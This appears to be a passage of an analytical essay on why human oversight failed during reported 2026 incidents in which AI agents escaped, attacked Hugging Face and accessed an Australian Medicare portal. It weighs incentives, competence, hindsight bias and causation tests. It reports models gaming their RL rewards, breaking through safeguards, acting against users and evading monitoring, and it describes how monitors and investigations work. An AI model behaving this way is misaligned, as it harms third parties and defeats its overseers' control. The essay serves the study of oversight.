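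Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. The new tests address the lack of knowledge, and the promise also addresses the incentive. But the promise matters only when testers dislike an update that users like. An investigator could look for such updates since May 2025 and check whether OpenAI blocked any.

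### Whether behaviour changed when the incentives did

Another test for an incentive limit is whether the same people behave differently once their incentives change. If a release date was all that held them back, they should act when not acting becomes worse for them, even if they have learned nothing new. If they did not understand the problem, a stronger incentive might make them look harder, but they would still have to find out what was wrong.

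The incentives changed abruptly in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, another escape would have been far more embarrassing for any AI company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both then did things that slowed their own work, several of which involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

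| Date in 2026 | Action | What the company had learned | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of RL on a new model | The model was gaming its rewards | None over these incidents |
| April | Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | None over these incidents |
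| From late July | Anthropic paused some cyber tests and, for several weeks, higher-risk RL | Its models had broken into real organisations | High |
| July to August | OpenAI stopped many tool-using runs, then paused RL on its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its next model might be a critical cyber risk | High |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model had broken through its new safeguards | High |

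OpenAI says securing its research had "incurred great cost and delays". It now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to what the two employees had reportedly wanted. The executive Thibault Sottiaux also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, according to one of NDTV's sources.

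These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders had the practical authority to stop expensive work and that the company could greatly expand its monitoring within weeks. Therefore, if the warning reached its most senior leaders, a lack of power cannot explain why they did not act in the spring.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause four days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Altman called for shared industry standards but said that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". So competition did not make a pause impossible. Two weeks is a short pause, though, and neither company stopped altogether.

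The cancelled release contrasts most strikingly with the emails. In the spring, executives reportedly told worried employees that the schedule came first. In September, according to Frenkel and colleagues, OpenAI cancelled a release because its own researchers had raised concerns. But those researchers could point to safeguards that had just failed, so the company had both better evidence and stronger reasons to listen.

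### Publicity and information arrived together

That difficulty affects all the pauses after July. The attack brought bad publicity, which changed the companies' incentives, but the companies also learned something about their models from it. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk framework. Anthropic has said that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread and longer-standing than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

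Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' petition for a way to slow AI development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

The two managers in the earlier example show why these causes are hard to separate. After a public disaster, the one who underestimated the danger corrects her estimate, and the one who felt only a fifth of the harm learns that the public will now hold her responsible for all of it. Both now delay the release. An investigator who sees only that they changed their minds cannot tell which had misjudged the risk and which had too little incentive to delay.

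The two causes can be told apart when only one changes. Anthropic acted in February and April, before any of these incidents became public, so it was willing to make some sacrifices because of information alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists the reassignment of engineers among the changes Anthropic disclosed after the incidents, but Anthropic says the effort began in early April and that most teams had met its goals by early summer. Anthropic's product teams also paused most new features.

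This is evidence against the view that AI companies act on safety only after a scandal. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the work, because it believed its new model was valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to target. The effort also did not cover tests run by third parties, in which Anthropic's models later harmed other organisations. That gap is consistent with Anthropic protecting itself first, but also with it not having thought of third-party tests.

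OpenAI's reassignment of engineers comes closer to a change in incentives without new information, since employees had been warning about weak security for years. But the weaknesses had also become more dangerous. Most of OpenAI's code was in one large, complicated repository that many employees could read. Its size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI's systems and reached the repository. Leaders who had dismissed the warnings in 2023 therefore had a new reason to take them seriously, apart from the publicity.

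How a company pauses may also suggest why. A pause meant to improve its reputation works only if people hear about it. Anthropic did not reveal its RL pause until 31 August, and OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about when its own had begun. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other research. These facts fit genuine concern slightly better than a wish to look careful, though each company may have expected credit later.

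How the companies treat equally dangerous tests in a year with little press coverage should provide better evidence of their motives. A leader who paused because of the publicity has less reason to be careful once it fades, whereas one who has learned that unmonitored tests are dangerous will still know it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A written rule specifying in advance which findings will stop a training run would also make motives easier to judge, because outsiders could compare the date of the finding with the date of the pause.

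### The delay in telling Australia

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. For most of that time, the company apparently did not know about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before the company told the government.

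Sending an email takes little skill or authority, so those 29 days are a useful test of willingness. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. But the email had only five paragraphs, and OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for security tip-offs. Until it arrived, the agency responsible did not know about the flaw and could not fix it. Anthropic had taken no more than three days after identifying its own incidents to notify the organisations it could reach, so a quick warning was possible.

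Delay alone does not prove that OpenAI wanted to hide the breach. After the email arrived, news of it took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, although the agency had much less to lose by passing it on. OpenAI had also found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, which may have made the matter seem less urgent. It offered to brief the agency and provide evidence, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to keep the incident quiet.

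Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). His statement describes the delay in telling Australia as a misjudgment about when to speak. OpenAI's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September could show whether anyone had proposed telling Australia sooner and, if so, why the company waited.

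## How far the available records can support a diagnosis

Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, so to diagnose an oversight failure they rely on company reports, court testimony, articles based on what staff told reporters, and a few outside investigations. Even if every fact in these records is correct, the diagnosis can still be wrong, because people read them knowing what happened next and the records leave out most of the cases needed for comparison.

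### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then used it to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

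People who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who thought the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. For a stalemate followed by a peace settlement, the figures were 12.3 and 27.0 per cent. The ending also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or as others who did not know it would have. They still rated the reported outcome too likely.

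An error of that size can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, releasing was defensible at a probability of 0.04 but not above 0.06. If an investigator's estimate rose in the same proportion as the estimate for a British victory, 0.04 would become about 0.07, and the release would look indefensible.

Hindsight bias can also make a misjudgment look like an incentive limit. An investigator who finds the danger obvious, and who knows that the overseer was intelligent, will naturally look for a motive. A 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff offers a partial remedy. It found that the bias shrank when people had to explain how things could have turned out differently. For example, before judging OpenAI's on-call staff, an investigator could write down how the test the staff allowed to continue on 27 June might have ended harmlessly.

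Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result, and it persists even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision on a seven-point scale, from clearly correct to inexcusable. They rated such decisions more highly when the patient survived, although they knew everything the doctor knew. Those they asked said the outcome should not count.

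Professionals also judge the same care more harshly when the injury is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

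Similarly, few people examine an executive's decision to override a warning unless something goes wrong, and then the decision looks reckless even if the odds were good.

Some accounts of the Hugging Face attack claim more than the record supports. OpenAI wrote in its technical report only of an earlier response, but The Next Web turned this into a headline saying that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. An earlier response might also have failed, as the one on 5 July did. Mowshowitz wrote that an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI reported only that a team had observed the activity.

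In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident", which is some evidence that it was difficult to foresee. If it surprised someone who studies AI misbehaviour for a living, it is hard to blame an on-call engineer for not predicting it in June. But noticing that agents were moving through OpenAI's own network did not require predicting an attack on another company.

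### Warnings that came to nothing

A warning that preceded a disaster means little unless we know how many similar warnings were not followed by one. Suppose a hypothetical AI company runs 2,000 tests in a year, and staff warn that 400 of them are poorly monitored. Four tests end in serious harm. Staff had warned about three of them, but also about 397 tests that did not end in serious harm.

| Invented example | Serious harm | No serious harm | Chance of serious harm |
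|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had warned | 3 | 397 | 0.75% |
| Nobody had warned | 1 | 1,599 | 0.06% |

A reporter who starts from this company's disasters will find that staff had warned about three-quarters of them. An executive who reads the warnings as they arrive would be right to think that each has less than a 1 per cent chance of coming true. The warnings are still valuable, because the tests that staff warned about are twelve times as likely to end in disaster as the others.

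Whether the executive should have acted depends on what acting would have cost. At a probability of 0.75 per cent, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 133 times its cost. Switching on an existing monitor might easily meet that threshold, but cancelling every test that draws a complaint might not. A warning from staff is therefore not enough to show a failure.

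Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings staff gave or how many proved unfounded, and the New York Times account gives neither figure. The same figures are missing for earlier alerts like the one on 27 June. The on-call staff's advice that day was a reasonable application of experience if they had traced 200 earlier alerts to hacking tests and all 200 were harmless, but not if there had been only three and one was serious.

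By May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, but we can't tell from them how many alarming-looking runs turned out to be innocent.

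A feature of OpenAI's newer monitoring system could help with the related problem of dangers that nobody flags. The system's first layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends the next reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that this layer did not flag, because it is still finding out whether the layer catches unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A company could check its human overseers the same way, by having a second person re-examine a random sample of the alerts that on-call staff had closed.

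### Who leaves evidence behind

Press accounts will overrepresent oversight failures caused by limits of incentive and power relative to those caused by limits of competence. An employee whose managers overruled her has a reason to keep her emails and perhaps to show them to a reporter. But if nobody noticed a danger, there are no emails about it, and a responder who misread an alert has little reason to tell anyone.

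People who leave a company also write more about it than people who stay. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for more than three years, most recently on safety transparency. He argued that the company fixes problems only once they appear, and that it should learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. His view deserves weight because he knew the company from inside, but colleagues who thought the safety culture was sound had less reason to write an essay about it. He also described a general attitude, which cannot show why particular people let a particular test continue.

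When companies report on their own failures, they are biased toward technical explanations. They can announce a technical fault and its repair in the same report. A statement that a named manager understood a warning and put the schedule first would help anyone suing the company and embarrass a person who may still work there. Companies also have some good reasons to leave people out, since they owe their staff privacy and a fair hearing, and technical details are more useful to other AI companies.

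OpenAI's August blog post explained the attack under six headings, which fit this pattern. Five are about how the models behaved or why, and the sixth is about which safeguards covered internal tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated until September, OpenAI says it first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and later as the result of misaligned models. Neither explanation covers what the staff were thinking.

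Readers can still reach a different diagnosis from the same document. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, concluded that the technical report exposed significant gaps in monitoring and governance and showed how people had missed warning signs.

A diagnosis is weak evidence if its source would have offered it whatever had happened. Statements against the speaker's interest are more useful. OpenAI did not have to disclose that its on-call staff had investigated the June alert and let the test continue, so the disclosure is more believable than its assurance that the new monitors would have caught the attack.

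### The review OpenAI has not published

OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers the alert of 27 June in three sentences. It says it focuses on technical lessons, and that OpenAI is separately reviewing how the company responds to alignment incidents during training and testing. It also says OpenAI is "looking closely at the process and operating practices" behind its detection and response before the attack.

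That second review is the one that could separate the causes, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its results by early November. OpenAI's follow-up of 29 October is mainly about software. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded attack with its new monitors running, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. OpenAI has not published any independent check of the replay. The follow-up's one fact about people is that a member of staff began reviewing an alert three minutes after the monitors raised it during an incident in September, and it includes nothing comparable about June.

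The technical report contains one clue about authority. OpenAI plans to clarify who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart after a misalignment incident. This suggests that in June and July it may not have been clear who could stop a test, which would be a limit of power. But companies often promise clearer responsibilities after an incident, whether or not confusion caused it.

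OpenAI says that CrowdStrike and other experts were retained to assist its outside lawyers. American law often lets a company keep such work confidential, so outsiders may never see much of it, even if it includes the best account of what the staff knew.

### The terms of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research wrote the only independent report on the attack that drew on access inside OpenAI. Their investigators spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

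The return visits mattered because OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. That set could show how agents broke in, but it was more likely to miss agents that had used the message board without breaking in. In August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler search for contact with the message board, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

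Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the alert of 27 June, but virtually all the data came from the last week. The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions. Six concerned the agents and the instructions they received, and the seventh, which OpenAI added, asked whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. None was about what OpenAI's staff had noticed, understood or decided.

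Under the agreement, the investigators would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They also would not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, and OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but those conversations were about the agents and the data.

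OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

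Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and some thought a report should not count as independent if its subject could redact it. They also pointed out that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. METR partly concedes this. In a footnote, it says it knew it might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. It also estimates that its free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000.

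These terms matter more for what the human overseers did, where the investigators had almost no evidence, than for the agents' behaviour, where they had strong evidence. Even a bigger team with no redactions would have said little about the overseers if it had answered the same seven questions. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreement, so no outside party has confirmed OpenAI's account of what its staff did.

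METR's later work for Anthropic shows how much such terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

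| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Company's rights over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Redact non-public information | Some technical details and most of the quoted reasoning |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | One internal document | Redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive access over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

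Anthropic had the most power over the October review and redacted nothing, perhaps because a review of its own document contained little confidential information. In November, METR could at least say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A company may want to redact more when an investigator sees more, so a lack of redactions is not evidence of a thorough investigation.

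### Whether trained analysts agree

Even a complete record needs somebody to interpret it. Accident investigators have studied how consistently they interpret records, often using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). HFACS began in American naval aviation and sorts causes into 19 categories, from an operator's errors to how senior managers run the organisation.

The results depend heavily on the task. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), who included the scheme's two inventors, gave 125 safety professionals a two-day course and then asked them to classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents. The professionals agreed with one another well enough for the researchers to call the scheme reliable, and agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers when they repeated the task two weeks later. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version at an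 air traffic control unit, where people coded whole incident reports. Agreement was low for detailed descriptions and for broad categories, and the participants doubted that anyone could use the scheme consistently.

A likely reason for the difference is that Ergai and colleagues had already done much of the analysis. They gave people one short cause at a time, with five examples for each category, whereas an investigator usually has to find the causes in a long, untidy account. Diagnosing an AI company is more like the investigator's task, and the available record is less detailed than a military incident report.

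Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable the classifications are. If two analysts each put 70 per cent of cases under incentives and 30 per cent under competence at random, they would still agree 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Analysts who agree may also all be wrong, since they have usually read the same documents and know the same outcome. Low agreement would still be informative. If five people separately classified the decision of 27 June and gave three different answers, nobody should report a single cause with confidence.

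### What an independent investigation would need

In late July 2026, METR called on AI companies to record incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, the investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

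METR uses "root causes" mainly to mean the models' motives and how training produced them. Most of the access it asks for would not help explain a human decision, but interviews with staff and systematic records would. Records that include minor incidents would supply some of the missing comparisons.

Aviation offers a model for the human side. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records. It lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but they do not take part in its analysis or decide the probable cause. An AI equivalent would probably need a law, because a company that invites investigators can also choose their questions.

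To tell the causes apart, the investigators would need records that OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly not released.

| Question | Record | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone notice? | All alerts from the period, including those staff closed | Shows how unusual the important alert looked |
| Did they understand? | Notes and severity ratings written before the outcome | Gives their estimate of the danger, free of hindsight |
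| Did it reach someone with authority? | Logs of who opened the warning, and papers for meetings | Separates people who received a warning from people who read it |
| Could that person act? | The rules in force that day, and earlier attempts to stop tests, including failed ones | Separates formal from practical authority |
| Did that person choose not to? | Messages about cost and deadlines, and decisions on similar warnings when no deadline was near | Shows whether the schedule changed the decision |

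Many of these records are easy to lose because chat systems delete old messages and companies rewrite policies. When OpenAI's responders took the compromised server offline on 5 July, they kept a copy of its storage. A company could likewise preserve its staff's tickets and messages from the moment it opens an incident.

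## Whether smarter overseers would have changed the outcome

Question 6 is about what somebody else would have done in place of OpenAI's on-call staff. Tickets and messages from 27 June 2026 could show what the staff thought of the alert, but to answer this question an investigator has to imagine a replacement and work out where events would have gone differently. Accident investigators have a standard way of doing this, although they mostly use it to decide whether somebody deserves blame.

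### The substitution test

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, takes the test from Neil Johnston, who worked on aviation safety. The investigator mentally replaces the person whose unsafe act contributed to an accident with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the newcomer would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked to the people involved at the time. If not, Johnston thought that blaming the original person would only "obscure systemic deficiencies". Reason suggests also asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

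If the newcomer would have done better, Reason's scheme has the investigator look for poor training, poor selection or inexperience before blaming the person. If she finds any of these, she attributes the error to the organisation. She considers negligence only if she finds none of them. EPUT, a National Health Service trust in Essex, has its investigators make similar checks, including whether the person missed training that her colleagues received and whether senior staff failed to supervise her.

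Johnston's version replaces the overseer with someone of roughly the same ability. To test the effect of intelligence, the investigator has to change only the overseer's reasoning ability and keep her information, authority, pay and deadlines the same. The smarter replacement gets no extra training and has not read OpenAI's report on the outcome.

This version is harder to run because there are no colleagues with enhanced intelligence to consult. An investigator could approximate it by showing the original ticket, without the outcome, to engineers at other companies who have taken a reasoning test. If the best scorers let the run continue as often as everyone else, more intelligence, at least within the normal range, probably would not have helped that night.

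A test of whether a smarter responder would have changed the outcome should also hold fixed the information that reached the original responder and what she could have obtained by asking, rather than what she knew by the end of the shift. A smarter responder who saw the same alert might ask for a second log within a minute, and the test should allow this because asking good questions is a large part of being intelligent.

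Even by Yudkowsky and Soares's account on the website for If Anyone Builds It, raising intelligence without changing the deadline would not solve the hardest problem, so they want the race halted first.

### Whom to replace

In the invented case of the Thursday-evening alert, the original responder might have closed it as a logging fault, while a sharper one might have reported it. Stopping the release would still depend on the same manager and vice-president.

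Replacing the whole safety staff could have done much more, especially if the new staff had started a year earlier. They would have written the alert rules, decided which tests to monitor and checked one another's conclusions, so the responder might have received a much clearer alert. But they would still have reported to people who could overrule them.

Replacing the executives as well complicates the test because they set the deadlines, pay and authority that it holds fixed for everyone else. The best solution is probably to hold fixed what the executives want and what they cannot choose, such as their rivals and the law, and then ask whether more capable people would have set a different release date. They might have if the executives chose the original date because they underestimated the danger, but they would have had no obvious reason to change it if the executives were trying to beat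 a rival.

The claim that smarter overseers would have prevented a failure is incomplete unless it specifies which overseers would have been smarter, and from when. A smarter safety staff hired in 2025 might have prevented the failure even if a smarter responder replacing a colleague for one night would not have.

### When either of two failures would have been enough

Lawyers traditionally use a simpler test of cause, called the "but-for" test. *The structural model interpretation of the NESS test* (2004) describes it as whether the injury would have occurred without the defendant's wrongful act. The test usually agrees with common sense, but it can give the wrong answer when there are two or more potential causes.

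Suppose the responder misreads the alert, but the manager's incentives would have led him to release the model even if she had read it correctly. Correcting her reading alone would not have prevented the harm, and neither would correcting his incentives alone, because he would never have heard about the alert. Neither failure passes the but-for test, so an investigator who relied on that test would have to conclude that neither contributed to the harm.

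If two reviewers each had an effective veto over a harmful release and both approved it, either could have prevented the harm by refusing. Each can truthfully say that the other could have stopped it, and if an investigator held each of them fully responsible, their shares would add up to 200 per cent.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed replacing the but-for test with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Something is a cause under the NESS test if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. If two factories each put enough poison into a river to kill the fish, both are causes, though neither passes the but-for test. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the NESS test to earlier work by Hart and Honoré and recommends that Scottish courts consider it.

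The responder's misreading counts as a cause under the NESS test. The manager's attitude is harder to classify, since he never had a decision to make. A court might reasonably ignore it, but a company choosing a remedy should take it into account. If the company trains the responder and leaves the manager's incentives alone, the next alert will end the same way. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat therefore has to test remedies in combination as well as one at a time.

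### A model with five steps

A simple model makes the combinations easier to compare. For an overseer's warning to avert harm, somebody has to notice the problem, understand it and pass it on to a person with authority. That person has to be willing to act, and has to manage to stop the activity in time. Multiplying the chances of the five steps gives the chance of averting the harm:

P = noticed × understood × passed on × willing × stopped in time.

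The first two steps depend on competence, the third on information flow, the fourth on incentive, and the fifth mostly on power but also on skill. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, P is 0.054.

| Change | Chance of averting the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Understanding rises from 0.5 to 0.95 | 10.3% |
| Willingness rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 16.2% |
| Both | 30.8% |

Near-perfect understanding almost doubles the chance of success, but only to about one in ten. Even if greater intelligence made noticing, understanding and stopping certain, the chance would be only 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, because the warning would still have to reach someone and that person would have to want to act.

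These results depend entirely on the invented numbers. If willingness were 0.9 and understanding only 0.1, the chance of averting harm would be 3.2 per cent. Making the decision-maker perfectly willing would raise it to only 3.6 per cent, while raising understanding to 0.95 would raise it to 30.8 per cent. People who expect future AI systems to be much harder to understand are in effect predicting numbers like these.

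An overseer may also be able to warn more than once. With four separate warnings and the original values, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19.9 per cent if the warnings are independent, and better understanding raises it to 35.1 per cent. But the same executive may decide all four times. If there is a 30 per cent chance that he would act on such warnings and a 70 per cent chance that he never would, the figures fall to 16.4 and 24.4 per cent. The chance of success then cannot exceed 30 per cent, however many good warnings he gets.

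### Why there is no single share of blame

The table cannot show how much of the failure was due to poor understanding and how much to unwillingness, because the effect of improving each depends on which improves first, and neither order is more correct. Together, the two changes add 25.4 points. Better understanding adds 4.9 points if it comes first, when most warnings still meet an unwilling manager, but 14.6 points if willingness has already improved. Willingness adds 10.8 points if it comes first and 20.5 if it comes second.

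The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing the gains from cooperation, resolves this by averaging each factor's contribution over the possible orders. The average is (4.9 + 14.6)/2, or 9.7 points, for understanding and (10.8 + 20.5)/2, or 15.7, for willingness, and the two add up to the full gain.

The split is fair in a precise sense, but it divides the benefit of two proposed improvements, not the blame for the original failure. If the company could raise willingness only to 0.6, the shares would be 7.3 points for understanding and 7.8 for willingness, even though the failure itself would be the same. A figure such as "62 per cent a matter of incentives" therefore depends on which improvements are assumed.

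### Whether better understanding improves the other steps

Multiplying the five numbers is valid if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The risky assumption is that improving one step doesn't affect the others. Capable people might well improve several steps at once, for instance by designing a better way to report problems.

Reason's account of aviation shows how much the design of a reporting scheme can matter. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in the whole of 1995. The rate at which British Airways flight crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reason lists five features of such schemes: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, separation between those who collect the reports and those who can punish, quick and useful feedback,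 and a form that is easy to fill in.

Suppose more capable staff in the model raised understanding to 0.95 and also raised the chance that a warning gets through from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of averting harm would be 16.4 per cent, slightly higher than the 16.2 per cent from a more willing manager alone. So intelligence could help more by getting warnings through than by improving understanding.

But an AI company can copy these reporting schemes without inventing anything, since the American one dates from 1976. The protection also has to come from someone with power, and even a very skilled safety engineer cannot promise her colleagues immunity from their own managers. American pilots who reported an inadvertent violation within ten days could escape a fine or suspension because the regulator had agreed not to impose one, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and incompetence.

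More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, either. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from the workforce but no significant fall in the accident rate. The researchers then trained people to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Accidents remained as frequent as before, but injuries became 56 per cent less severe. This suggests that a reporting channel is more useful when the people using it understand what they are looking at, which contradicts the model's assumption, and that a training course can teach them enough to help.

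### Whether able people rationalise better

Intelligence might also make an overseer worse at one of the other steps. Someone who wants a release to go ahead can look for reasons to dismiss a warning, and a cleverer person may find better ones. If that made her less willing to act, a drop in willingness from 0.3 to about 0.16 would cancel the benefit of raising understanding to 0.95.

The best-known evidence for this worry is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw a table of results from a fictional study and had to say which conclusion it supported. For some the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned carrying concealed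 handguns. The researchers chose the figures so that comparing raw counts instead of rates gave the wrong answer, and 59 per cent of participants answered incorrectly.

Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream data, which 75 per cent of the top tenth of scorers interpreted correctly. Only 57 per cent of the same group interpreted the gun ban data correctly, and their errors matched their politics. Participants who answered seven numeracy questions correctly were 45 percentage points more likely to interpret the gun data correctly when the right answer suited their political side than when it did not. The gap was 25 points for those who answered three correctly, a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

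Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people check a result more carefully when they dislike it. A numerate conservative who glances at the table and thinks the ban cut crime has a reason to look again and the skill to find the mistake. If he likes what he first sees, he stops there. They add that this can be sensible for the individual, because a wrong belief about gun control does him no harm, while disagreeing with his friends may harm him a lot.

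Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) cite one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six papers that did not, and three with mixed results. Their own study, with an analysis registered in advance, covered gun control and four other divisive topics in a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans.

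Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so they were biased. But numeracy improved accuracy by practically the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, more numerate participants showed less bias, if anything. The political gap was 19 points among participants below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, though the test for whether the gap varied with numeracy was not statistically significant.

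*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports similarly mixed results. More numerate participants judged two fictitious studies more evenly. Numeracy had no significant effect on how much people favoured the study that agreed with them, but the data could not rule out an effect.

Stagnaro and colleagues' study deserves more weight than Kahan's because it was twice as large and covered more topics. Most likely, more able people are more accurate but roughly as biased as everyone else. In the model, this means that raising understanding would probably not change willingness. So these studies support neither the fear that enhanced overseers would explain away every warning nor the hope that they would stop rationalising. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that hope is about people far more able than any who have been tested.

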